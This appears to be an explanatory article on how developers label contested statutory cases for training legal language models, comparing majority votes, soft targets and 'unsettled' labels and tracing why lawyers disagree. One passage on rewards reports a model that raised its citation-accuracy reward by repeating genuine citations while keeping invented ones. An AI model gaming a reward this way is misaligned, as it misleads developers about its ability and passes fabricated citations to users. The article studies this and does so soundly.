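# Labeling contested statutory cases: abstention, graded confidence or majority verdict

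## Contested statutory cases and the labels they can be given

Applying a statute means deciding whether its general wording covers a particular set of facts. Many cases are settled, meaning that competent lawyers agree on them, apart from mistakes. Others are contested, meaning that competent lawyers still disagree even when they all have the same facts and legal sources. Developers who train language models to apply statutes need both kinds of case answered by lawyers, and the answer attached to each example is its label. When the lawyers split, the developer can record the majority's verdict, a probability that reflects the split, or a third answer meaning that the law does not yet determine the case.

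### Applying a rule to facts

A common scheme divides legal reasoning into issue, rule, application and conclusion. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use it to sort the difficulties that judges face. They warn that real legal argument is far more complicated and that the scheme has no separate step for establishing the facts. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park and a warden stops a woman on an electric scooter. The issue is whether she broke the by-law, and the rule is one short sentence. The difficulty is in the application, which depends on whether an electric scooter is a "vehicle".

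*Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide for the United States Congress, opens with the same ban and describes five kinds of evidence that judges use. A lawyer in the scooter case might consider the word's ordinary use or read the neighbouring provisions (a clause on parking fees would suggest that the council had motor traffic in mind). She might apply a canon of construction, a standing presumption about how to read statutes. She might also search the record of the council's debates, or ask how the ban has worked so far and what each reading would lead to. Textualists rely mainly on a statute's words, while purposivists give priority to its aim, so two careful lawyers can weigh the same evidence differently.

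A judge who finds the arguments evenly balanced still has to rule. As Linna and Linna put it, a judge cannot answer *non liquet*, "it is not clear". Court records therefore hold a verdict for every case that a judge decided, however doubtful the law was, and a model trained only on verdicts gets no examples labeled "unsettled". Lawyers who label cases for a developer have no duty to decide, so they can answer that the law does not settle the case if the labeling form includes that option.

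### Three cases, three kinds of label

In an invented example, ten lawyers vote separately on whether the by-law "No vehicles in the park", which no court has yet interpreted, covers three sets of facts. All ten vote that it covers an ordinary car driven through the gate. For an adult's electric scooter, seven vote yes and three no. For a battery-powered ride-on toy car with a small child at the wheel, they split five to five. The vote share for "yes", the fraction of experts who choose that verdict, is therefore 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5.

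| Case | Vote | Majority label | Soft target | Scheme with an unsettled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 to 0 | yes | 1.0 | yes |
| Electric scooter | 7 to 3 | yes | 0.7 | yes or unsettled, depending on the threshold |
| Ride-on toy car | 5 to 5 | tie | 0.5 | unsettled |

The majority label records the verdict but not the vote count, so the model receives the same label for the scooter and the car. The lawyers tied on the toy car, so it has no majority label, and the developer has to break the tie by some rule, ask an eleventh lawyer or drop the case.

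A soft target is a probability that the model learns to reproduce instead of a yes or no. It records how the lawyers split but not why, so a target of 0.5 could mean that the law is unsettled or that five of the lawyers misread the by-law.

The unsettled label needs a cut-off, called the abstention threshold. If a verdict requires eight votes out of ten, the scooter is labeled "unsettled", but if six are enough, it is labeled "yes". The unsettled label is one form of abstention, which means any output without a verdict, including those given because facts are missing or the model lacks the knowledge to answer. But "unsettled" also makes a claim about the law, and that claim can be false, as it would be for the car.

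The label a contested case receives can depend on the rule for combining annotators' answers. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three law-trained annotators answer fourteen questions about the legal outlook behind each of 220 United States Supreme Court opinions. Every question offered two opposed answers and a third, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Pairs of annotators gave the same answer about 69% of the time. The dataset keeps all three annotators' answers, and the paper describes two ways to merge them. Under majority vote, an answer given by at least two annotators wins, and a three-way split becomes "hard to say". Under the unanimity rule, anything short of three matching answers becomes "hard to say". A two-to-one split for one of the opposed answers is therefore a firm answer under majority vote and an abstention under unanimity. These questions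 concern judges' philosophies, not whether a statute applies, but the rules would work the same way for statutory questions. The third option also covers both an annotator not knowing the answer and the question having no clear answer, and a label for unsettled cases has to distinguish the two.

Judges' votes can be treated the same way. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, used fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where a Chamber of seven judges decides most cases by majority. If a Chamber finds a violation by four votes to three, one of their methods labels the case "violation". Another uses the average vote, 4/7 or about 0.57. A third enters the case seven times, once with each judge's vote, at a seventh of the normal weight, and a fourth excludes the case because the judges were not unanimous. They trained the same kind of model on each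 version and found that the choice of method could change its behaviour significantly. Their experiment cannot show which method is best, because the test against rulings of the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, had only 34 cases, and the methods built on judges' votes differed from one another by less than repeated training runs of a single method did.

Steging and Zbiegień also distinguish indeterminate labels from indeterminate law. A label is indeterminate when nobody can know the outcome, for instance because the parties settled before judgment. The law is indeterminate when the rules don't yield a single answer. If the woman on the scooter pays her fine, the dataset has no ruling for her case, even though the by-law may be clear.

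### Does the law have an answer in contested cases?

Legal philosophers have long disputed whether "unsettled" can ever be a true label, and the example of a ban on vehicles in the park comes from that dispute. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) argued that general words can guide people only if they have standard instances that nobody doubts. He called these the "core of settled meaning", surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". An automobile is in the core of "vehicle", while a toy automobile is one of his examples of a doubtful case. In the penumbra, the verdict cannot be deduced from the rule, so whoever applies the rule has to choose.

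Hart thought the choice could be rational rather than arbitrary if the judge made it in light of the rule's purpose. He contrasted this with a judge who treats some features of the standard case (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) as a definition. That judge would have to ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles, whatever the social consequences. Some of the five lawyers who voted against the toy car may have reasoned this way, but we can't tell from the vote count.

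Lon Fuller questioned even the core with an example that Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet the ban hardly seems aimed at it. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself. Labeling requires only a weaker conclusion, that the ten-to-nothing vote applies to the full facts the lawyers read and not to the word "car". The lawyers may well disagree if the same car is mounted on a pedestal.

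Ronald Dworkin was the main opponent of the idea that hard cases lack answers. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid and a contract that Tom and Tim sign on a Sunday. The community is deeply divided over whether that is sacrilege. Dworkin denied that this division shows the question has no right answer. Lawyers treat every contract as either "valid" or "not valid", and they have no word for one that is neither.

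He also argued that a vague word does not make the law vague, because the law includes principles for dealing with vague words. As an example, which he did not endorse, he gave the principle that a vague statute changes the law only within its indisputable core. If that principle governed and the scooter lay outside the core, the scooter would be allowed, and the vagueness of "vehicle" would not make the legal answer uncertain.

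Dworkin thought a legal answer could be true even when nobody could prove it. For him, an answer is right if the best justification of the settled law supports it over its opposite. He judged justifications by how well they fit that law and by how good they are as political morality. He compared this to a game in which readers of Dickens argue about things the novel leaves out of David Copperfield's life. The players can have better and worse reasons for their answers without being able to prove them. He thought exact ties would be so rare in a developed legal system as to be "exotic". A sceptic about moral truth will not accept this account, and Dworkin conceded that he had not shown such scepticism to be impossible. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, takes the theory to need right answers to most evaluative questions, which leaves room for exceptions.

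Dworkin wrote that lawyers often disagree about which side has the better case, but that it will be rare for many of them to agree that neither does. The five-to-five vote on the toy car is a disagreement about which side has the better case, and possibly none of the ten lawyers thinks the arguments are balanced. If all ten had answered "the law does not settle this", that would be much better evidence for an unsettled label, but a yes-or-no ballot doesn't offer that answer.

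Hart's view favours the label "unsettled" for the toy car, since on his account there was no answer for the lawyers to find. Dworkin's view favours a verdict or a soft target. On his view, a soft target of 0.7 can stand for a credence, the probability that one person or model gives to a verdict. He would consider "unsettled" nearly always false if it means that no answer exists.

But neither view determines which label to use. A follower of Hart who wants a model to forecast rulings has good reason to use soft targets, because judges in the penumbra must choose and their choices may follow a pattern. A follower of Dworkin may still prefer to abstain on the toy car, because a right answer doesn't help the annotator if nobody can identify it. On either view, a majority of seven lawyers out of ten can be wrong about the scooter.

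A later ruling can settle a contested case, so a label of "unsettled" is true only as of a date. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) describe John Horty's theory that precedents, rather than a fixed core of meaning, determine how a word applies. Each decision ranks some reasons above others. Suppose a court has held that mopeds are banned vehicles because they have motors and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, and that this outweighs the fact that people ride them for fun. A later court must then also ban a motorized scooter that poses the same danger. One such ruling could turn the seven-to-three vote into ten to nothing, even if the by-law stayed the same.

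### From label to reward

Some training methods have the model imitate the label directly. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces an answer, a program or a second model gives it a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), for example, one version of a model received +10 if it predicted a court's final order correctly and 0 otherwise. If the scooter case had the majority label "yes", the same scheme would give 10 for "yes" and 0 for either "no" or "unsettled".

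Developers can reward more than the verdict. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a sequence of five training tasks that starts with rewards a program can check objectively and moves towards grading against a rubric. In the experiment with court orders, rewarding the quality of the reasoning produced more correct final orders than rewarding correct orders did.

Training raises the score it rewards, even if the score doesn't measure the intended skill. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a model earned an extra reward for the share of its statutory citations that were genuine. It learned to raise that share by adding genuine citations alongside the invented ones, but it didn't get meaningfully better at applying statutes. For example, if an answer has three genuine citations and one invented one, the share is 75%. Citing each genuine source three times raises the share to 90% without removing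 the invented citation.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence are correct. In contested cases, whether a claim counts as correct depends on how the case is labeled. Suppose lawyers split seven to three for "yes" on each of a hundred cases, as with the scooter, and a model answers "yes, 70%" every time. If the majority label counts as the truth, the model is right every time and looks badly underconfident. If the truth is the vote of one lawyer drawn at random, the model is right about seventy times and looks perfectly calibrated. The problem also arises outside law. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), on the labeling of emotions in text, cites earlier work that rejects the standard calibration measures wherever human annotators disagree.

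A badly chosen label or reward can lead to two errors. Excessive hedging means abstaining, or giving middling confidence, on settled cases, as when a model gives a 60% chance that the ban covers the car. False certainty means giving a high-confidence verdict on a contested case, as when the model gives a 98% chance that the ban covers the toy car. Zheng and colleagues count similar errors when comparing models with annotators. They label the error "uncertain" when the annotator chose a side and the model did not, and "overconfident" in the reverse case.

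A well-calibrated model can still make these errors. Suppose the three park cases come up equally often, and each time the answer of a randomly drawn lawyer is treated as correct. The average vote share for "yes" is (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.73. A model that answers "yes, 73%" to every case is then perfectly calibrated, even though it is underconfident about the car and overconfident about the toy car.

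The scooter is harder to judge. If the three dissenters hold a view that a competent lawyer can hold, a confident "yes" conveys false certainty. If they overlooked a definition in the by-law, the case was already settled, and labeling it "unsettled" would be a mistake.

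## Finding out why experts disagree

Suppose seven lawyers say that a park's vehicle ban covers an electric scooter and three say it doesn't. The case is contested only if all ten are working from the same facts and sources, and after a first vote nobody has checked that they are. The developer has to find out what the lawyers disagreed about before treating the split as evidence that the law is unsettled.

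### Five causes of a split vote

The simplest cause of disagreement is a slip, as when a lawyer writes that the scooter is plainly a vehicle and then ticks "no". An unclear instruction can also split a panel. If the form asks whether the scooter "is banned", one lawyer may answer whether the by-law covers it and another whether a warden would enforce the rule. Sometimes the facts are incomplete. If the warden stopped a woman "with" a scooter, some readers will picture her riding it and others pushing it. Lawyers also know different sources, and only one may have seen a transport act that treats light electric scooters as bicycles. Finally, two lawyers who share all the facts and sources may still read the by-law differently, because one goes by the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" and the other by the purpose of the ban.

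| Cause | Repair | Label after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ask the lawyer to confirm the answer | Depends on the corrected vote |
| Unclear instruction | Rewrite the question and ask everyone again | Depends on the new vote |
| Missing or ambiguous facts | Add the fact, or write two separate cases | Depends on the new vote, or "facts missing" if nobody can supply them |
| Different knowledge of the sources | Share the sources and ask again | Depends on the new vote |
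| Real conflict of readings | None | Unsettled, or a lasting soft target |

Only a real disagreement about what the statute means justifies a permanent "unsettled" label or soft target. If seven of ten lawyers voted "yes" only because they had never heard of the transport act, a soft target of 0.7 trains the model to repeat their mistake. A developer could still use that number to forecast how lawyers will vote, but it would be weak evidence of what the law means.

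In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) give a longer list for cases from the European Court of Human Rights, tracing disagreement either to the data or to the annotator. The data causes are genuine ambiguity, flaws in how someone wrote up the facts, and missing context, which includes gaps in the guidelines. The annotator causes are careless errors, personal viewpoint (including differences in training), and change over time, whether in the annotator or in the law. They call genuine ambiguity in law "normative uncertainty", which arises when a court could justify an outcome by several interpretations. The five causes above largely overlap with these, but group disagreements by the repair they need.

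Two human rights lawyers read the facts of 40 cases for the same study. For each article that the applicant relied on, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words that supported the prediction. The researchers measured agreement on the highlighted words with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across 76 case-article pairs, kappa averaged only 0.24.

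Xu and colleagues then checked which features of a case were associated with low agreement. The court's public database often records an applicant's main allegation but omits the subsidiary ones. The researchers restored the omitted allegations by hand, but kappa still averaged 0.09 on them, compared with 0.28 on the rest. The lawyers explained that they also needed to know which allegations were the main ones. Agreement was also low on Article 6, which contains many separate fair-trial guarantees, because the task did not specify which one was at issue.

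The two lawyers agreed more on cases that had split the judges (0.34) than on unanimous ones (0.22), possibly because later rulings had settled the point that divided the court. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two people, and lawyers who highlight different sentences may still agree on the verdict. But in this dataset, missing information was more clearly linked to disagreement than unsettled law was.

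### Sorting the disagreements step by step

First, each lawyer works alone, gives a verdict and writes a few sentences naming the facts assumed, the sources used and the reading adopted. (The wording of the question and the size of the panel need separate decisions.) Lawyers in the majority have to give reasons too, because they may have reached the same verdict from incompatible assumptions. Highlighting text is a poor substitute for written reasons because, as Xu and colleagues concede, two experts can mark the same words for different reasons.

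If writing a reason takes five minutes per case, ten lawyers who each label 1,000 cases will spend more than 800 extra hours on reasons. Asking for reasons only after a split would take less time, but by then the lawyers know that somebody disagreed and may defend their votes instead of explaining how they reached them.

Suppose one of the three "no" voters in the scooter case wrote an argument for "yes". She confirms that she ticked the wrong box, and the vote becomes eight to two.

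Next, the organiser checks the lawyers' reasons to see whether they were answering different questions. One of the two remaining dissenters had assumed that the woman was pushing the scooter. The organiser changes "with a scooter" to "riding a scooter" and puts the new description to all ten lawyers, since the change could also affect the "yes" votes. The dissenter switches to "yes", making the vote nine to one. Pushing a scooter through the park can become a separate case.

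Both kinds of gap appear in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024), in which law students marked definitions, exceptions, obligations and similar elements in 200 provisions. Under the guidelines, annotators had to mark references to documents that count as "law", and one annotator included technical standards while another did not. In another provision, goods labeled before a certain date "may continue to be placed on the market". Only some annotators marked this as an exception, and none of them could check because they saw the provision without the rule it might depart from.

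Fixing an instruction takes more work than fixing a fact, because the new wording can invalidate answers to every other case, and it may take several attempts to get right. In *Annotators-in-the-loop*, Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023) had nine Italian lawyers negotiate their own guidelines over three meetings while dividing 50 judgments into sections such as facts, claims, reasoning and decision. After the third meeting, the lawyers still interpreted the guidelines differently when a judge announced a decision in the middle of the reasoning.

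In the third step, the organiser collects every source that any lawyer cited, checks that each is still in force and sends them all to the panel for a second vote. The one remaining dissenter on the scooter had cited the transport act. After reading it, four of the nine "yes" voters change to "no" because they think the act's definition carries over to park by-laws. The other five think it governs only roads. The vote is now five to five, and all ten lawyers have the same facts and sources.

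The sorted vote supports neither the majority label of "yes" nor the soft target of 0.7 that the first vote would have produced. Sorting can therefore widen a split as well as close one. The second round should also include some cases on which the first vote was unanimous, since ten lawyers can agree because none of them has found the relevant act. This round requires another set of paid answers and the time of somebody who can search for sources and check them.

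An adjudicator then examines any remaining disagreement. Adjudicators usually pick the winning answer, but this one decides only whether any of the first four causes is still present and whether a competent lawyer could defend each remaining reading. If none of those causes is present and every remaining reading is defensible, the case is contested, whichever reading the adjudicator prefers. This step takes a senior lawyer's time and still leaves some discretion, since an adjudicator can dismiss a reading as indefensible simply because she dislikes it. Having a second adjudicator review a sample of cases would show how often that happens.

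The last step is to record both votes, the reasons, the cause of each change, the readings that remain and the date. Storing this information costs almost nothing compared with collecting it. Developers can later use the record to apply a different abstention threshold, or to revise the label after a new ruling, without hiring the lawyers again.

### How pressure to agree erases real disagreement

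Van Dijck and colleagues measured agreement at three points, so the effects of revision and adjudication on the labels can be seen separately. Groups of two or three students first labeled the provisions independently. The researchers then told them where they disagreed, but not what the others had answered, and asked them to reconsider without consulting one another. Finally, one of the researchers acted as arbiter and reviewed the remaining conflicts. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa and can handle three annotators, for five of the categories.

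| Category | First labels | After blind revision | After the arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Prohibition | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Exception | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Blind revision probably removed many slips. The three annotators marked 14, 9 and 8 prohibitions in the first round and 15, 13 and 12 after a second look, so two of them had apparently overlooked some. They were unlikely to be deferring to a colleague, because nobody had told them what to find. But revision did not bring the annotators closer together on rights.

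The arbiter was supposed to correct only misapplications of the guidelines, so that any remaining disagreement would be genuine. Hardly any remained in most categories, and van Dijck and colleagues thought it more likely that the arbiter had imposed his own interpretation of the guidelines. If so, the 0.98 for prohibitions reflects how much he changed the three annotators' labels.

They also had the students label 20 of the provisions a second time. On conditional ("if-then") statements, one student agreed well with both colleagues (kappa 0.71 and 0.79) but not with the student's own earlier labels (−0.08). The researchers inferred that this student saw several solutions as justified, since a careless annotator would have disagreed with colleagues too. For rights, each student was fairly consistent over time but disagreed with the others, as one would expect if they held different but stable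 ideas of what a right is. Twenty provisions are too few to establish either explanation, especially the one for rights, because each student marked at most three rights in that sample. Still, having lawyers answer some cases twice is an easy way to estimate how much of their disagreement is just inconsistency.

Discussion can create the same pressure as an arbiter. If two of the five lawyers who would exempt the toy car give way to a senior colleague, a five-to-five vote becomes seven to three without any new fact or source. One safeguard is to count a changed vote only if the voter names the fact, source or mistake that prompted the change. Van Dijck and colleagues still recommend revision through discussion as the most likely way to reduce disagreement while preserving genuine differences. Their experiment didn't test this, because they barred discussion during the revision round.

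Discussion doesn't always produce conformity, though. The Italian lawyers in Zanoli and colleagues' study met between snapshots of the data, but on average they kept about 96% of their labeled passages from one snapshot to the next. Their agreement on the main sections ended at 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. The researchers deliberately kept the remaining differences rather than appointing a senior annotator to resolve them.

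Careful sorting takes a lot of work. Each student in the EU study trained for four to eight hours a week over three months, then spent 30 to 50 hours annotating. In total, the eight students spent roughly 650 to 1,230 hours on 200 provisions. Van Dijck and colleagues concluded that it might be unrealistic to expect datasets of around 10,000 annotations made with this much care.

Most existing datasets don't let an outsider repeat the sorting. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) reviewed 29 publications to see how legal machine-learning datasets handle disagreement, and found that every dataset had all traces of it removed. The builders often explained little about how they got from the first annotations to the final "gold standard". Van Dijck and colleagues report the review's average agreement scores as 0.76 for Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. Those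 averages are respectable, but they only measure how much annotators disagreed. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell whether a disagreement came from a slip or from a real conflict of readings.

Labeling can hide expert disagreement in several ways. In an overview of earlier work on classifying legal norms, van Dijck and colleagues list a dataset of German tenancy law that a single expert labeled, so no disagreement could appear. In another dataset, a third expert decided whenever two others differed, and in yet another, the researchers discussed their conflicts until they agreed. A model trained on any of these datasets receives a firm label for every sentence, even those on which lawyers would still disagree.

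### The disputed pairs in the French Civil Code study

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) published enough counts to trace disagreements from the first votes through the adjudicator's rulings to the models' errors. They asked whether a passage from a French court decision applies a particular article of the Civil Code without citing it. A court might apply the presumption of good faith in article 2274, without mentioning the article, by holding that growing rent arrears don't prove bad faith. This question is about what a court did rather than whether a statute covers some facts, so a disputed pair of passage and article isn't necessarily a contested case, but the dispute can have the same five causes.

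The researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs of passages and articles. A search model proposed 40,566 pairs, and OpenAI's o3 model, instructed to answer "no" when in doubt, accepted 4,206 of them. One of the researchers picked 1,015 of these, covering 418 articles, for annotation. Two legally trained annotators then judged all 1,015.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
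| First annotator: yes | 425 | 83 |
| First annotator: no | 256 | 251 |

The two annotators agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6%. The first answered "yes" to 50% of the pairs and the second to 67%, so they would have agreed on about half by chance. Kappa, the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, is (0.666 − 0.500)/(1 − 0.500), or about 0.33. It is low partly because of how the pairs were selected. On a control sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same annotators agreed on 98.

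A third expert ruled on the 339 disputed pairs and answered "no" to 314 (92.6%). In 147 of these, the expert found that the passage only described facts or a party's claims, and in 61, that a special body of rules applied instead of the article. The expert put the other 106 in a residual "no" category. The final labels were 450 "yes" and 565 "no".

Floro and colleagues compare the disputed pairs to Hart's penumbra and say that their data are consistent with genuine ambiguity but don't prove it. The skew counts against ambiguity. If both answers were defensible for most of these pairs, a third lawyer would be unlikely to give the same answer 93% of the time, unless she had a rule for doubtful pairs, such as answering "no" unless the court clearly applies the article. The prompt for o3 contained such a rule, but the human annotators' instructions, as the researchers reproduce them, contained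 only the question of whether the article was implicitly applied and a list of possible answers.

A looser standard on the second annotator's part could explain at most some of the disagreements. The second annotator said "yes" to 173 more pairs than the first, and the third expert sided with the first annotator in 73.5% of the disputes. But if the two annotators had differed only in strictness, the first would never have said "yes" where the second said "no", and that happened 83 times.

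The published percentages imply that the third expert rejected 240 of the 256 pairs (94%) that only the second annotator accepted, and 74 of the 83 (89%) that only the first accepted. The high rejection rate in both groups suggests that she was stricter than both annotators on these pairs. We can't tell whether she would have been equally strict about the 425 pairs that both accepted, because she never judged them.

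Individual disputes seem to have several causes. In one passage, a woman "denies having waived" a time limit, in words close to those of article 2251. The first annotator saw the legal standard for a waiver in the passage, while the other two experts noticed that the court was only reporting her argument. The first annotator probably slipped, or else the instructions didn't make clear whether reporting a rule counts as applying it. In another passage, a court described a copy of a credit offer as the "beginning of proof in writing", a phrase from article 1361. The second annotator thought that the court was applying the article. The first disagreed because consumer credit has its own rules of proof in a different code, and the third expert agreed with the first. The experts may have known different sources, but they might still disagree after reading both codes, since lawyers can differ on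 whether a court that borrows a phrase from the Civil Code is applying the Code.

The skew looks more like the result of an unclear instruction about what "apply" means, made worse by differences in how strict the annotators were, than the result of 339 penumbral cases. To test this, the researchers could give the first two annotators the third expert's criterion and ask them to judge the disputed pairs again without seeing the earlier answers. They could also have new experts judge a mix of disputed and undisputed pairs without knowing which were which. Any pair that still split the experts would be a much better candidate for the penumbra.

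The models' errors don't show why experts disagree either. The best ensemble, which combined four models, wrongly answered "yes" 66 times, and 45 of those errors (68%) fell on disputed pairs. Comparing that share with the third of the dataset that was disputed overstates the concentration, because a wrong "yes" is possible only where the final label is "no", and 56% of those pairs were disputed. If the errors had been spread evenly across them, about 37 would have fallen on disputed pairs. The error rate was 14.3% on disputed negatives and 8.4% on undisputed ones. In 37 of the 66 errors, the passage contained the statute's language although the court wasn't applying the article, and such wording could mislead a hurried lawyer as easily as a model.

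Floro and colleagues also found that the ensemble's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was twice as large on disputed pairs (0.30 against 0.15). As in the scooter example, the result depends on which answers count as correct. The ensemble gave 29 of the disputed pairs a probability of "yes" between 50% and 60%, and the final label was "yes" for only 7% of them. The ensemble was badly overconfident when measured against the third expert's rulings, but about right when measured against the first two annotators, who by definition split one to one on every disputed pair.

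### When nobody can know the outcome

Court records also contain indeterminate labels, which Steging and Zbiegień distinguish from indeterminate law. Asking experts more questions can't resolve these labels. Some come from settlements, but there are other sources. Nobody learns whether a defendant who was refused bail would have returned for trial, or what a higher court would have decided in a case that the loser didn't appeal.

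Steging and Zbiegień wanted to predict rulings of the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, so they treated every judgment by an ordinary Chamber as indeterminate, even a unanimous one on a clear point of law. They compared nine methods for handling these judgments in training. Some used the Chamber's verdict or its judges' votes. Others included copying the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case and leaving the Chamber cases out. Each method relies on an assumption that nobody can verify. For one fairly ordinary case, the average predicted probability of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93 depending on the method. Leaving out the doubtful cases also introduces selection bias, because the disputes that people settle or decline to appeal are not a random sample.

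An outcome can be unknowable even when the law is clear. Lawyers can also remain divided about the by-law after a magistrate has decided a case, because the ruling binds no other court. A dataset of court outcomes should therefore mark a missing ruling as "outcome unknown", not "unsettled". If the developer wants to know what the by-law means, the panel can consider the facts as it would in any other case, and the developer should use "unsettled" only if the lawyers still disagree after the sorting.

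## What to ask the experts, and how many to ask

Lawyers with the same facts and sources can give different answers to differently worded questions. "Does the by-law cover the scooter?" calls for a verdict, while "How likely is it that the by-law covers the scooter?" calls for a credence. "What would the local court decide?" and "How would your colleagues vote?" call for forecasts. A developer who treats one kind of answer as another can mislabel a case even if every lawyer answered carefully.

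### Verdict, credence and forecast

Suppose each of ten lawyers thinks there is a 60% chance that the by-law covers the electric scooter. If the developer asks for a verdict, all ten say "yes", and the scooter gets the same ten-to-nothing vote as the car. A developer who sees only the votes would record the case as settled, although every lawyer has serious doubts.

The majority vote and the average credence can even favor different answers. If seven lawyers lean to "yes" at 55% and three are 95% sure of "no", the vote is seven to three for "yes", but the average credence in "yes" is (7 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.05)/10, or 0.40. If the seven are instead 95% sure of "yes", the average is 0.68. A seven-to-three vote for "yes" is compatible with any average credence from about 0.35 to 0.85.

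A forecast can differ from both the verdict and the credence. One lawyer might be 90% sure that the by-law, properly read, doesn't cover scooters, because the council was worried about cars. Her verdict is "no" and her credence in "yes" is 0.1. But she might also know that the local magistrates read by-laws literally, and so forecast a conviction with probability 0.8. These answers are consistent. The developer needs the forecast if the model is supposed to predict court decisions, and the verdict or credence if it is supposed to interpret the law.

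The three answers also differ in how easily they can be checked. A forecast of a ruling can be checked only if a court rules, while a forecast of colleagues' votes can be checked as soon as the panel has voted. A credence about the right reading is harder to check, unless the developer accepts a later ruling as the truth. If a lawyer shares Hart's view that cases in the penumbra have no right answer yet, her credence may not be a probability. She may write "60%" to mean that the arguments for "yes" are somewhat stronger. The developer should therefore define the percentage in the instructions.

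People also use confidence scales differently. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) corrected for this by checking how often other annotators agreed with a person at each level of confidence. Using the annotators' raw confidence in the training labels raised the classifier's score from 71.0 to 73.7 out of 100 on tweets about vaccines and from 68.2 to 71.1 on articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation. Correcting the confidence raised the score on the tweets from 74.5 to 75.2 when the labels also included annotators' second choices, but on the articles, where fewer annotators had judged the same items, it lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4.

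The case for collecting experts' confidence ratings is stronger than the case for correcting those ratings. Wu and colleagues assumed that every item has one true label, and they tested their correction on items where confident annotators agreed. The correction treats agreement with other annotators as a sign of reliability, so on a contested case it could give less weight to an expert with a good argument just because she often dissents.

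### How wording changes the answer

A statute can be called ambiguous because the reader is unsure what it means, or because readers would disagree, however sure each of them is. The ten lawyers at 60% vote unanimously even though each is unsure. If ten lawyers split five to five and each is certain, the by-law is ambiguous only in the second sense. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, tested whether it matters which sense a question asks about.

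A study described in Litigation & Trial's blog post *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students, giving them statutes and facts to which the statutes might apply. The post reprints one of the cases. A federal law sets a five-year minimum sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. The defendant sold 50 milligrams of LSD on blotter paper, and the drug and paper together weighed five grams. The students had to consider whether the paper's weight counts toward the one-gram threshold.

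When Farnsworth and colleagues asked students whether a statute was ambiguous, those with strong policy preferences about the outcome were much less likely to say it was. Asking whether two readings were plausible caused a similar problem. But when the students were asked whether ordinary readers of English would agree on the meaning, their answers did not show this bias. The researchers suggested that the first two questions lead people to consult how sure they feel, which depends partly on what they want, while the last makes them think about how other people would read the statute.

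The result for "plausible" readings also applies to the adjudicator who decides which readings are defensible. If she wants scooters out of the park, she may sincerely dismiss the reading that would allow them.

In a follow-up survey, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) measured how strongly preferences affect judgments of what a statute means. They gave more than 1,500 law students cases adapted from the United States Supreme Court. Each student rated which side should win as a matter of policy, on a four-point scale from strongly favouring the defendant to strongly favouring the government. They then told students to set that preference aside and rate which side's reading was better, also on a four-point scale. Some students judged the ordinary meaning for themselves, others what the drafters intended, and others what ordinary readers would think.

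The table, calculated from the published regressions, shows the average shift in a student's reading for each one-point shift in policy preference. A value of 0 would mean that preferences made no difference.

| Question in the case | Own view of ordinary meaning | Drafters' intent | Ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a seller of child pornography know the performer is a minor? | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
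| Must a person who makes a false statement know that it concerns a federal agency? | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Do "attorney's fees" include experts' fees? | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Does trading a gun for drugs "use" it? | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| All four cases | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Asking about ordinary readers reduced the influence of preferences by about 60% overall. The change was most striking in the first case, where 85% of the students who strongly wanted the government to win thought its reading better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the question was about ordinary readers, the figures were 37% and 40%.

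Farnsworth and colleagues also asked some students to predict which reading a court would adopt. These predictions followed the students' preferences too, but less strongly than the students' own readings did (0.18 against 0.38 in the gun case, and 0.16 against 0.43 in the fees case). In the fees case the influence was also slightly weaker than for ordinary readers, but the difference is too small to mean much. Predicting a court's reading may therefore reduce the bias somewhat, but it doesn't remove it.

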